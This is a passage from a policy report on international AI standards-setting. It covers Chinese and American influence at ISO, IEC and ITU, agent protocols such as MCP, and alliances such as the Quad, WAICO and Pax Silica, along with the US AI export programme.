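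This makes it hard to describe China's rise at ISO as a takeover. But the benchmark is rough, because the patents and papers cover all fields, not just AI, and the Centre warns that Chinese subsidies may inflate the numbers. There is also no rule that a country's posts should match its research output. The European countries have more posts than their patents or papers would predict, which fits Mattli and Büthe's theory that influence comes from well-organised participation.

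### Facial recognition at ITU-T

The best-known dispute over an AI standard began in December 2019, when the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition, video monitoring and the surveillance of cities and vehicles. The companies included ZTE, the camera maker Dahua and the state-owned operator China Telecom. One draft suggested that police could use facial recognition to check people in public places, employers could use it to record attendance, and cameras could match faces against a blacklist. The draft also recommended storing features such as race and skin colour.

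Critics objected that such a text went beyond engineering. A standard can specify how a camera sends an image to a database without suggesting that police should keep a blacklist or record people's race. If a government later copied the text into a tender, these policing choices could pass as technical requirements. The case still influences American policy. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the US government complained that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

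ITU-T has adopted standards in this area, including requirements for "intelligent visual surveillance" in 2015 and an architecture for such systems in 2019. But their adoption does not show that the disputed passages survived, and outsiders cannot check because the authorship records are missing. Approval is also a weak test, since only two of the 2,766 ITU-T work items that Exovera examined had the status "not approved", although members had dropped others or carried them over to the next period. A text that passes may have faced little opposition because few of the people who would object were present.

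The least documented part of the case is who used the standards. The usual fear is that governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia will write ITU standards into their rules and then buy Chinese equipment. ITU standards do sometimes become national rules. The North American telephone numbering plan, for example, follows one. But there is no public count of the cities or police forces that apply the surveillance standards. Exovera recommended that the United States make additional funding for standards bodies conditional on publishing information about uptake as well as authorship.

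Exports do not prove that a standard has influence. Chinese companies were already selling surveillance systems in dozens of countries by 2019, so a foreign city may have bought Chinese cameras because of their price or a loan. To show that the standard mattered, a researcher would need a tender or regulation that cites it, preferably one that excluded a supplier for not complying.

Such evidence exists for other face standards. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, adopted an ISO/IEC format for the facial image in electronic passports, and countries that issue these passports use it so that border systems elsewhere can read them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests the accuracy of facial recognition software submitted by companies from many countries, and Chinese companies such as Yitu have advertised their results. Through these tests,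 NIST gained influence over how Chinese companies measure their products without needing a committee vote.

China could lead an international standard that its own companies do not follow. One of the projects that the regulator promoted in November 2026 is ISO/IEC TS 25568, a guide to risks in generative AI, which China leads in SC 42. In December 2025 SESEC observed Chinese experts discussing a national standard on the same subject. The main drafters of the national standard, from Alibaba Cloud, also contribute to the international one. They planned to borrow the international standard's framework but thought its technical content was unlikely to be directly applicable in China. Many of their colleagues wanted to publish the national standard first.

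According to 付, Fan Kefeng, vice-president of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, said that EU institutions had adopted the data quality standard ISO/IEC 5259-4 as an important technical reference for assessing AI compliance. He did not name the institutions. Even if he is right, a technical reference is less useful to a supplier than a harmonised standard, which gives a presumption of compliance with EU law.

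### Protocols for AI agents

The most widely used specifications for AI agents came from outside ISO, IEC and ITU. One is Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), a format for connecting models to tools. In April 2025, Google released Agent2Agent, a protocol that lets agents from different makers exchange messages and divide up tasks. Developers can use the two together. For example, one agent can pass a job to another through Agent2Agent, and the second agent can then search a database through MCP.

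The companies that created the protocols no longer own them. In June 2025 Google gave Agent2Agent to the Linux Foundation, an American non-profit that hosts open-source software. Amazon, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow joined as founding partners. In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund within the Linux Foundation that Anthropic set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. Amazon, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft also backed the fund.

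The fund's governing board decides on budgets, members and new projects. MCP's maintainers, the engineers responsible for the specification, still control its technical content, and the existing maintainers stayed on when ownership changed. Anyone can publicly propose a change, but the process has no national bodies and no rule of one vote per country. A government that dislikes a decision cannot formally block it, though it can regulate products that use the protocol.

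Influence is easier to trace here than at ISO. The project's public records show who proposed a change, who argued against it and which wording the maintainers accepted. Use is also better documented. When Anthropic handed MCP over, it reported more than 10,000 active public servers offering tools through the protocol and 97 million monthly downloads of the software kits for building with it. Downloads overstate the number of users, because automated systems fetch the same software repeatedly, but the servers show that many organisations have built software that relies on the specification.

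By these measures, American companies have more influence over agent protocols than over anything in SC 42's programme. Chinese companies use their work too, with Alibaba Cloud and Baidu both adding support for MCP in 2025. But China is also developing its own specifications. In December 2025, SESEC listed nine national guidance documents, including seven on connecting agents. The seven cover how agents identify themselves, find each other, interact and call on tools, so they overlap with both American protocols. Chinese officials may later turn them into voluntary or even mandatory national standards. If the mandatory versions were incompatible with MCP, companies selling agents in China would have to support two systems.

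### NIST and CAISI

The US government has tried to support the industry's lead in standards work without taking over. NIST publishes guidance, runs tests and sends experts to committees, but it has no vote at ISO. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed and refocused NIST's AI centre, the US AI Safety Institute, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI evaluates AI models, works with companies through voluntary agreements and represents American interests in international discussions.

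In February 2026 CAISI launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative. It aims to help industry develop standards for agents, strengthen American leadership in international bodies and support open-source protocols. The programme also includes research on security and identity, such as how a bank could verify that an agent requesting a payment has the customer's permission. MCP lets an agent connect to the bank's software, but the bank still has to decide which actions to allow and who to hold responsible if something goes wrong.

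NIST is also experimenting with "zero drafts". Its staff write a preliminary text, collect public comments and then offer the result to a standards body as a starting point. The first subjects include how to document datasets and models, and how to test and evaluate AI systems. The process addresses the American weakness that Mattli and Büthe identified, since companies can learn about a proposal and comment on it before a committee has fixed its scope. It could also help researchers measure influence, because the drafts are public and anyone with a copy of the eventual standard will be able to check how much of NIST's wording it contains.

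## Do alliances change who writes the standards?

Allied states can influence AI standards by voting together in a standards body, having their experts agree on wording and tests beforehand, or writing standards for their own use. Western governments and China have tried all three. Their alliances have won elections and issued many statements of principle, but few have produced a text or test that an engineer could apply to an AI system.

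### Elections at ITU

Alliances compete for votes most openly at ITU. ITU's *Election process PP22* explains that its member states elect five officials every four years, whereas other UN agencies have a single elected head. The five are the secretary-general, the deputy secretary-general and the directors of three bureaux, one of which supports ITU-T. Houlin Zhao of China was elected secretary-general in 2014 (ITU, 2014) and served until the end of 2022.

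The election to succeed Zhao came seven months after Russia invaded Ukraine. Doreen Bogdan-Martin of the United States stood against Rashid Ismailov of Russia, and Reuters described the vote as a test of how many countries still sided with Russia. Bogdan-Martin won by 139 votes to 25, according to ITU (2022). Another eight states took part but backed neither candidate. The last contested race, in 2006, was much closer. Mali's candidate beat Germany's by 95 votes to 60, according to The Record's *US candidate defeats Russian rival to head UN tech agency* (2022).

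The ballot was secret, so an ally could promise support and then vote the other way without anyone finding out. Secrecy also makes the result hard to interpret. Some states may have voted to protest the invasion, and others because they preferred Bogdan-Martin, who already ran ITU's development bureau.

American allies ran against each other in the other races that year, so those races don't fit a contest between two blocs. ITU (2022) reported that Seizo Onoe of Japan received 93 votes for director of the standardisation bureau, Bilel Jamoussi of Tunisia 65 and Thomas Zielke of Germany 21. It also reported that Lithuania's candidate for deputy won 105 votes, South Korea's 59 and Samoa's 12.

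In November 2026 the member states met again in Doha. Bogdan-Martin ran unopposed and won 164 of the 173 votes cast, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*. Onoe kept the standardisation bureau. Nele Leosk of Estonia unexpectedly beat the sitting development director, Cosmas Zavazava of Zimbabwe, and candidates from Bahrain and France took the other two posts. Russia won no seat on ITU's governing bodies. China and the United States won seats on the Council, which controls the budget, and on the board that settles disputes over radio frequencies.

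Alexander, who used to handle internet policy for the US government, concludes in *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling* (2026) that democratic nations control ITU's leadership and that Europe and the Trump administration still cooperate there despite their other disputes. The claim about leadership is true of four of the five posts, but the fifth belongs to Bahrain, a monarchy in which the king holds most of the power.

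Despite the American victories of 2022 and 2026, the United States can't count on a majority on every question. In 2025 China offered to host the next world radio conference in Shanghai and to pay for delegates from the least developed countries to attend. The United States proposed an American city or Geneva instead. The ITU Council chose Shanghai, according to the consultancy Access Partnership (2025).

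Winning an ITU election also gives a country little direct control over standards. The secretary-general manages ITU's staff and budget, and the standardisation director runs the office that serves the study groups, but neither votes on Recommendations. Huawei's New IP proposal failed while Zhao was secretary-general, and China's share of ITU-T contributions had already risen steeply by 2010, four years before his election.

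A slower effect is possible, because Zhao had been deputy since 2007 and had run the standardisation bureau before that. Someone in those jobs can hire staff, encourage new members and promote particular subjects. Klotz's count of contributions stops in 2022, so it can't show whether China's share has changed under an American secretary-general and a Japanese standards director.

Alliances probably have more effect on ITU's mandate, which the same conference sets. Regional groups prepare for the conference months ahead. EU ministers approved common positions on 8 June 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *ITU's plenipotentiærkonference 2026* (2026). MEA Tech Watch's *Qatar Takes Key Role in Arab Preparations for ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026* reports that Arab states had their own working groups on policy and legal questions.

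Governments meeting in Doha made AI standards for security and interoperability one of ITU's priorities for the next four years. They were more divided over proposals to give ITU a larger role in internet addresses and network security. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that 158 of the 179 states present signed the final texts, and that ITU's closing announcement did not explain how the internet disputes ended. A bloc that opposes a larger role for ITU can keep a subject out of it altogether by winning the vote, but if the bloc loses, companies and experts still have to write the standards that follow.

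### Voting together at ISO and IEC

Bloc voting could have a more direct effect at ISO and IEC, where national bodies vote on the standards themselves. If forty of them voted for a draft at the enquiry stage, fourteen votes against would block it, because they would make up 25.9% of the total and the limit is a quarter. With only thirteen against, or 24.5%, the draft would pass if it also met the two-thirds rule for P-members.

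The Quad (Australia, India, Japan and the United States) is too small to stop a draft in this example. The 29 states that signed the treaty for the China-led World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2026 would have more than twice the votes needed, if all of them were full ISO members and voted against the draft. But ISO and IEC disregard negative votes that come without technical reasons, so someone in the bloc would have to read the draft and find technical faults in it rather than object on purely diplomatic grounds.

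There is no public evidence that either side votes this way on AI. Outsiders can't easily check, which is one reason the United States Studies Centre asks standards bodies to publish more about votes and proposals. Voting together would only let such a bloc block a text. To get its own text adopted, it would need experts to draft it and votes from two-thirds of the P-members.

### The Quad and the Trade and Technology Council

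In 2023 the Quad published principles on standards for critical and emerging technologies. According to the United States Studies Centre, the principles call for these technologies to reflect "our shared democratic values" and human rights, and also support industry-led, consensus-based standards work. These aims can conflict, because governments can't promise that the outcome will reflect their values if companies decide on technical merit. The principles contain no specification or test for AI, and they don't commit the four countries to a common position on any draft.

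The EU-US Trade and Technology Council (TTC) began work in 2021. *Small Yards, Big Tents* (Kerry, 2024) credits it with an agreed AI terminology, a comparison of how the two sides assess risk, and a plan for a code of conduct, which led to the G7's codes for AI developers.

The terminology is the closest of these to a standard. Its first edition, in 2023, defined 65 terms, and the two sides revised it in 2024. Officials took many of the definitions from existing documents, including ISO's. A shared list helps a European regulator and an American agency understand each other, but anyone drafting in SC 42 already had the definitions in ISO/IEC 22989. In their October 2023 code, the G7 countries ask developers of advanced AI to take steps such as testing their models before release and reporting serious incidents, but they don't specify which tests to run or what results would be good enough.

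The TTC also set up a "strategic standardisation information" mechanism, through which each side could alert the other to new standards work. Mattli and Büthe consider this kind of early warning very valuable. But critics quoted by the United States Studies Centre called the mechanism simply an agreement to exchange emails "when it is considered useful". Neither government had to pass a warning on to its companies or agree on a response.

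The TTC had better results on charging for electric lorries, where it backed a common high-power plug. Engineers from vehicle and charging companies on both sides of the Atlantic were already developing one, and they all needed it to fit each other's equipment. The AI work had no comparable group of engineers who would lose business without an agreement. The TTC also depended on support from senior politicians. Its ministers last met in April 2024, before the change of government in Washington.

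### Joint tests by the AI safety institutes

The strongest example of governments sharing technical work on AI is the network of AI safety institutes. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator. By then the American institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the British one had become the AI Security Institute.

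The network has run at least three joint tests. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, on questions about a supplied text, and in several languages. They found that small differences in method could change the results. For example, two laboratories using the same questions may report different scores for the same model if they word the instructions differently or allow it a different number of attempts.

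The second exercise covered ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Malay. Institutes translated prompts that asked for help with harmful acts, such as committing a crime, and checked whether two open-weight models refused. Safeguards tended to work slightly less well in languages other than English. The institutes also compared human scoring with scoring by another AI model and found that the automatic scores still needed human checks. In July 2025, a third exercise tested AI agents for fraud, cybersecurity risks and leaks of sensitive information.

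To run these tests, the institutes had to agree on prompts, settings and scoring, details that a testing standard specifies but an ordinary diplomatic statement leaves out. The method is useful to a laboratory even if no standards body adopts it, because the institutes can repeat it on the next model.

Still, a joint test has no formal status at ISO or IEC unless somebody takes the method through SC 42. CAISI could do part of this through NIST's experts and NIST's "zero draft" on testing. An SC 42 standard that used the network's rules on translation or scoring would be a clear sign of influence.

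Timing may also be a problem. ISO/IEC 42001 took more than three years to develop, whereas the institutes moved from testing chatbots to testing agents in less than one. If they submitted their methods to SC 42 now, the standard might appear several generations of models later. A manual they update themselves could therefore influence practice sooner.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American-led initiative on the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The United States launched it on 12 December 2025 with Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state in charge, estimated that the group has about 76% of the world's semiconductor manufacturing capacity, according to the transcript in Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026).

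The founding document is a declaration. Helberg described plans to recruit more members, coordinate policy and support industrial projects run by private companies. In the policy discussions, the governments are meant to agree on what counts as a "sensitive technology" and as "critical infrastructure". Those definitions would affect investment and trade, since a member could use them to decide whether a foreign company may buy a port. They would not cover how developers test models, and none of the plans Helberg described included an AI standard or a joint evaluation.

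The group could still influence standards through purchasing. If its members bought the same chips and software, or set common security requirements for data centres, suppliers would have a strong reason to comply. Helberg wants American-led systems to become the global default, and the US government also promotes packages of American AI for export. Such purchases and exports would mainly spread de facto standards, like the Model Context Protocol, and would depend on what the companies sold rather than what the nine governments signed.

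### NATO's own standards

An alliance can write binding requirements for itself, as NATO does. Experts from member states draft a technical document or choose a civilian standard that already meets the need. A standardisation agreement, or STANAG, then records the members' commitment to use it. Each government ratifies the agreement separately and may add reservations, for example that its navy will apply only part of the text. Once enough members have ratified it, NATO publishes the agreement, and governments carry it out through their own military rules and contracts.

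NATO has no court that can punish a member for ignoring a standardization agreement (STANAG), but members have practical reasons to comply. Soldiers from different countries can share ammunition only if it fits their rifles, and a STANAG on drones lets one country's control station exchange data with another country's aircraft. Ukraine has adopted many NATO standards without being a member because it receives weapons from NATO countries and has to use them together.

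NATO's work on AI has so far consisted mainly of principles and assessment tools. Its 2021 strategy set out six principles for responsible use, including lawfulness, reliability and the ability to switch a system off. In early 2023 its Data and AI Review Board began work on a certification standard to help companies and military users check AI projects against the principles, and hoped to finish it by the end of that year. When NATO revised its strategy in July 2024, an alliance-wide system for testing AI was still a goal. NATO keeps some of its technical standards out of public view, so it may have made more progress than these documents suggest.

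Buying a common product can be quicker than negotiating a NATO standardisation agreement (STANAG). In March 2025 NATO bought Maven Smart System for its operational command. The software, made by the American company Palantir, combines battlefield data and uses AI to help staff analyse it. National forces that want to exchange data with the command now have a reason to support the software's formats. The purchase therefore strengthens one company's specification without a STANAG. Any effect on hospitals, banks or other civilian users is doubtful, because they don't need to connect to a military command.

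### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's alternative, WAICO, has far more members than Pax Silica. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and Xi Jinping promoted it at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders that November. Twenty-nine states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, present. In discussing the agreement, Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, writes of becoming "the world's norms-setter" for AI.

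Besides China, the signatories were Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve other Asian countries, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The list includes neither the United States nor any EU country. Indonesia and South Africa signed (Digital Policy Alert, *Agreement on Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*, 2026). Representatives of Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July, bringing the total to at least 34, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

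The agreement creates an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), a statement from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The organisation follows the purposes of the UN Charter but is outside the UN system. The RCC, a regional communications body for former Soviet states, says the organisation's main functions include harmonising technical standards, making AI products work together and supporting open-source software. Fudan University reported that Xi had also named "technological standards" as a field for cooperation when he proposed the organisation.

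"Harmonising" could mean that WAICO recommends existing ISO standards to its members, helps them recognise one another's test results, or drafts its own standards. Drafting its own would make it a rival to SC 42, but the other two might increase the use of standards that Chinese experts helped write elsewhere. The official summary in China Daily's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists aims and principles but mentions no power to impose a standard. Without that power, each government would have to put a WAICO text into its own laws or contracts before companies had to follow it.

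China Daily calls the 29 states founding members because they signed the agreement. Under general treaty law, signing an agreement that requires ratification doesn't yet bind a state to carry it out. Each government must first complete its own procedure, which may include a vote in parliament, and the treaty takes effect only when the conditions it sets are met. The signatures announced in July and August 2026 are evidence of diplomatic support, but ratifications and budget payments would better show whether members intend to use the organisation.

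WAICO might have one legal advantage over an invitation-only club, whose standards could fail the test that WTO judges applied in the tuna dispute. China says that all parties are welcome to join WAICO. If the treaty guarantees this in practice, a WAICO standard would avoid that objection, though it would still have to satisfy the WTO committee's other principles.

WAICO could also help China inside ISO and IEC. A country that backs a new project there may also have to supply experts, and many developing countries have few AI specialists to send. At the launch, Xi promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, according to Caixin Global (2026). If some of those trainees later joined standards committees, China might find backers for its proposals more easily. This is speculative because the promise covers AI training in general and the trainees would represent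 their own countries, not China.

TNW reports that analysts see WAICO as an organisation for developing countries that have little say in the EU's AI Act or the G7's work. Those countries have no seat in the Quad or Pax Silica. A government with no AI company may sign more for training and access to models than because of its views on technical standards, so we can infer little from its signature about how it would vote on a standard.

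### China's bilateral agreements

China also cooperates on standards with individual countries. It had 107 standardisation agreements with bodies in 65 countries and with international and regional organisations, according to a Chinese government white paper of October 2023. Such agreements usually provide for exchanging information, translating standards or checking which ones are equivalent. Some lead to mutual recognition, in which each side accepts specified standards of the other. A Chinese exporter may then avoid redesigning a product, although the importing country may still require its own tests.

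The total covers all fields, from railways to farming, and doesn't show how many of the agreements mention AI or have changed an AI product. It also includes agreements with countries outside any China-led bloc, such as Britain and France, which were signed because companies on both sides want easier trade.

These agreements fit China's 2021 standards strategy, which, as Kerry describes it, called for standards partnerships, a network of cooperation through the Belt and Road Initiative (China's programme of investment abroad), and work through the BRICS group of emerging economies. The strategy also encouraged the adoption of international standards at home. Kerry sees China as both joining the existing system and promoting standards that suit its interests. He warns the United States and the EU against overreacting, because participants in international committees told him that attempts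 to manipulate the process had mostly failed.

### Evidence from company consortia

The best quantitative evidence about alliances concerns companies rather than states. *Competing Through Cooperation* (Leiponen, 2006) studied the Third Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), which writes the technical specifications for mobile networks. It followed the same companies over time to test whether they had more influence in 3GPP if they also belonged to outside technical consortia or had private alliances with other members.

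Leiponen looked at two stages of the work: a company's contributions to new specifications, and its success with change requests, which are formal proposals to alter a specification already under way. Success with change requests is a better measure of influence than the proposal counts researchers use for ITU-T, because a change request succeeds only if the committee accepts it.

Leiponen found that companies that took part in outside consortia contributed significantly more to new specifications. Once a company was central in the technical committees, it could influence the result further through change requests. Leiponen suggests more cautiously that private alliances with other members may also have helped those requests succeed. Consortia may help because their engineers discover objections early and settle them before the formal meeting, so several companies already support a proposal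 when it is presented.

The results don't prove that joining a consortium gives a company more influence. A company that is about to invest heavily in mobile technology may join more consortia and send more engineers to 3GPP for the same reason. Following companies over time helps separate the effect of membership from lasting differences between them, such as size, but a change in strategy can still affect both membership and influence. The study also concerns mobile networks in the early years of third-generation technology, where every product had to connect, a pressure that many AI standards lack.

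Even so, the findings suggest that alliances between governments are likely to matter when their members meet to discuss technical features and their engineers then help write the specification, as happened in Leiponen's consortia. The safety institutes' joint tests and the lorry-charging work resemble this. The Quad principles do not, because the leaders who issued them agreed on no technical feature and do not sit on the committees.

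Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity in 2021 to develop a format that records how somebody made or edited an image, including whether they used AI. The consortium has since begun to take its specification through ISO as ISO 22144. By the time national bodies see such a text, the companies have agreed on its design and built products around it, which makes it harder for governments and small companies to get changes. Leiponen advised policymakers to keep consortia open and their fees affordable for this reason.

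### Cooperation across the blocs

Standards officials also work with countries that their governments treat as rivals. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have a joint AI committee, JTC 21, which writes standards to support the EU's AI Act. Its chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. The conference opened the day after the WAICO signing in the same city.

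During the visit, Hallensleben held talks with the China Electronics Standardization Institute and the Chinese counterpart of SC 42. The talks covered both sides' regulations and possible cooperation on governance, testing and methods for writing standards. CEN-CENELEC (2026) reported a shared interest in "interoperable, internationally aligned approaches" but announced no joint text or test. So far the talks have produced less than the TTC, which produced its terminology with three years and the support of ministers.

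Both sides have reasons to continue. A Chinese company that sells AI in Europe has to know what JTC 21's standards will require, and European companies have the same need in China. According to Caixin Global, Guterres made a similar request at the Shanghai conference, calling for countries to recognise one another's standards on testing models, identifying risks and assigning liability. Europe and China could agree on how to run a test without agreeing on which uses of AI to permit.

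Some memberships also overlap. The United Arab Emirates belongs to both BRICS and Pax Silica. Serbia signed the WAICO treaty, but its national standards body is a full member of CEN and CENELEC and can vote on the standards that JTC 21 writes. CEN and CENELEC rules require members to adopt European standards as national ones and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with them. If WAICO published a standard that contradicted a European one, Serbia's standards body could not keep it as a national standard.

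## Does selling AI abroad spread the seller's standards?

In the earlier example of two blocs with rival AI standards, exports strengthened one bloc because the countries that bought its systems also adopted its standard. The American government expects real exports to work this way. President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025), sets the goal of having American "technologies, standards, and governance models" adopted worldwide. A White House fact sheet from the same day, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies*, lists promoting American standards among the benefits of exporting.

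Chinese policy puts more emphasis on standards as a way to win sales. Clingendael sums up this approach with a saying that ranks companies that make standards first, those that make technology second and those that only make products third. In plans from 2015 and 2018, the Chinese government aimed to get Belt and Road countries to recognise its manufacturing standards and adopt its telecommunications standards. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, the research firm Rhodium Group describes a sequence in which China develops a technology, proves it at home and then uses that success to shape global standards in its companies' favour.

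Five things have to happen for a sale to change an international standard. The buyer installs the product, and its programmers learn the interfaces and build other software around them. Replacing the product then becomes expensive, so the government writes tenders or regulations that suit what the country already has. Finally, its national body backs the seller's proposals in committees such as SC 42. If each of the last four steps followed the one before it in 70% of cases, only about a quarter of installations would lead to a supportive vote. There is good evidence that buyers install foreign AI and that some products are expensive to replace, but very little that this changes local rules or votes.

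### When a buyer is locked in

In 2025, American companies accounted for more than half of the money invested in AI data centres outside the United States and operated more than a quarter of those centres, according to IFP, a Washington think tank that advised the Commerce Department on AI exports.

IFP argues that what a company sells determines how long the customer stays. If an American company sells only chips, a Chinese competitor can supply the software that runs on them. If it sells a cloud service, the customer rents computing power, stores data and builds applications on the company's platform. A competitor then has to match the whole service, while the American company collects a subscription.

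Suppose a ministry pays $2 million a year for an American AI service and could run a Chinese open-weight model for $1.2 million a year. If switching models only means rewriting some instructions, retesting the system and retraining staff, it might cost $400,000, which the ministry would recover in six months. If the ministry also has to move its records, security settings and applications out of the American company's cloud, switching might cost $6 million, which would take seven and a half years to recover. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a foreign government may be locked into a cloud platform without being tied to any particular model.

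A common interface can also make it easier to switch to another supplier's model. A developer who has connected an agent to its tools through the Model Context Protocol can keep those connections when changing models, and Chinese companies also support the protocol. An American de facto standard can therefore spread while American models lose customers, and the reverse is possible.

### The American AI Exports Program

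The Commerce Department set up the American AI Exports Program to carry out Trump's order. From 1 April to 30 June 2026 it invited groups of companies, called consortia, to offer "full-stack" packages to foreign governments and businesses. Each package had to cover five layers:

- hardware and infrastructure, such as chips, servers, networking and cloud services
- systems for preparing and labelling data
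- AI models
- security for the models and the systems around them
- applications for particular uses, such as health care or farming

The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires an American company with no foreign parent to lead each consortium. American manufacturing should account for at least 51% of the hardware's value, though the Commerce Department can make exceptions. Americans must own at least 51% of any company whose model is in the package. A foreign open-weight model can qualify if an American-owned company deploys and supports it, unless the model comes from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China. Companies from those countries also can't be members, subcontractors or local partners.

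Once a package is approved, American officials may introduce the companies behind it to foreign buyers, speed up reviews of their export licences and refer them to federal lenders, but approval does not ensure a sale, a licence or a loan. The forms of support listed in the order include loans, guarantees, equity investments, political risk insurance and feasibility studies.

The two main lenders also have limited money. IFP puts their funding at about $305 billion over six years, which has to cover energy, transport and everything else they finance as well as AI. By comparison, the largest American cloud companies expected to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026 alone.

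Consortia submitted 78 applications to the US AI export program, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). David Fogel, a Commerce Department official, said this was three times what the department expected, as IANS reported in *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). But former officials had expected far more, according to a Politico report cited in *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) by GPPi, a research institute in Berlin.

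The department approved the first 33 consortia on 16 November 2026, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). By then the government had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, replacing "AI" with "SI", for "Super Intelligence". Salesforce, a business software company, leads one of the 33. Its package runs on Salesforce's cloud platform and combines Salesforce's models with other companies'.

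An approved consortium must be able to supply all five layers, but an individual sale may include only some of them. In a further phase, which opened on 30 November, companies can apply for support for a single deal without offering a full stack. This flexibility makes the programme more useful to exporters, but it weakens the lock-in argument, which depends on the customer buying several layers from the same side.

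Some of the biggest deals are for hardware. In November 2026 the United States agreed to allow exports to Qatar of advanced chips worth tens of billions of dollars (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). Such a deal gives Nvidia's programming tools more users, but chips alone don't commit Qatar to American models or testing methods.

It will be hard to tell what the programme itself achieves. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn against using it to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. GPPi also raises the possibility that the deals would happen without the programme, since American AI companies' foreign sales channels already seem to work well. Other American policies restrict some of the exports that the programme promotes. IFP gave Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia as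 examples of markets to prioritise, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil and Indonesia, with an exemption for American-owned companies.

### What "standards" means in an export package

Three months after Trump's order, the Commerce Department was still asking what role standards should have. In question 27 of 28 in a request for comments (Federal Register, 2025), it asked to what extent, and how, the programme should promote "high-quality technical standards abroad".

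The call for proposals names only two standards, both for cybersecurity and neither specific to AI. The NIST Cybersecurity Framework organises the tasks involved in managing security risks, and NIST Special Publication 800-53B lists sets of security controls for systems of different sensitivity. The call also allows "comparable frameworks appropriate to the target markets", so a consortium could presumably offer an international security standard instead. The call names no SC 42 standard, no method for testing models and no protocol for agents, and it doesn't require the buyer to adopt American rules or stop using Chinese products.

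Other official documents are no more precise. Under the government's AI Action Plan, quoted in IAPS's *Promoting the Stack*, deals should meet "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards". William Kimmitt, the under secretary responsible for the programme, spoke of infrastructure built on "American technology, standards, and values" in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026). In practice, an export package would mainly spread security practices and the interfaces of the chips and cloud services it contains.

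IFP's proposal that American exporters include testing kits with their AI could have more influence on standards. The kits, developed in consultation with CAISI, would let a foreign government check a model's performance and its compliance with local rules. If officials in many countries used the same kit, its methods could become a common way to measure AI without a vote at ISO. NIST gained influence over facial recognition in much this way. But a government that can test American models properly can also test Chinese models, and may end up preferring them.

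The American government can also try to change foreign rules directly, without relying on lock-in. Trump's order puts the State Department in charge of promoting American AI standards, encouraging "pro-innovation" regulation in partner countries and identifying technical barriers to trade. In July 2025, for example, Indonesia agreed as part of a tariff deal to accept cars built to American safety and emissions standards. If a country accepted an American AI standard on similar terms, the cause would be access to the American market, which AI export figures don't measure.

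### Chinese companies' difficulties abroad

On 8 April 2026 the China Electronics Standardization Institute held a symposium in Beijing on international AI standards. More than 30 senior standards officials and experts attended, from companies including Huawei, Alibaba, Xiaomi, SenseTime and ZTE. The problem they met to discuss, according to SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026), is that Chinese AI companies expanding abroad aren't fully aligned with international standards, adapt poorly to foreign rules and don't coordinate product development well with standards work. SESEC doesn't attribute these complaints to particular companies.

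Participants at the meeting concluded that standards had become critical for access to foreign markets, recognition of technical results and compliance with local rules. The companies' buyers already have requirements, which the companies want to meet or change. This suggests that exports don't reliably spread the seller's standards, because if they did, companies this large should have less trouble. Huawei reported on SC 42, a state research academy on ITU, and Alibaba on the IETF's work on AI agents, so they are trying to influence buyers' requirements through committees as well as sales.

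Some of the standards a Chinese company might take abroad are international in origin. In October 2025 China published a national standard that grades how well organisations manage AI risk, from "initial" to "optimization". It draws on ISO/IEC 23894, the international guidance on AI risk, which Europe has also adopted. According to SESEC, this shared basis could help a company prepare for both Chinese assessments and the EU's AI Act. The Chinese standard also covers risks such as deepfakes and "information cocoons", in which people see only content that matches their existing interests.

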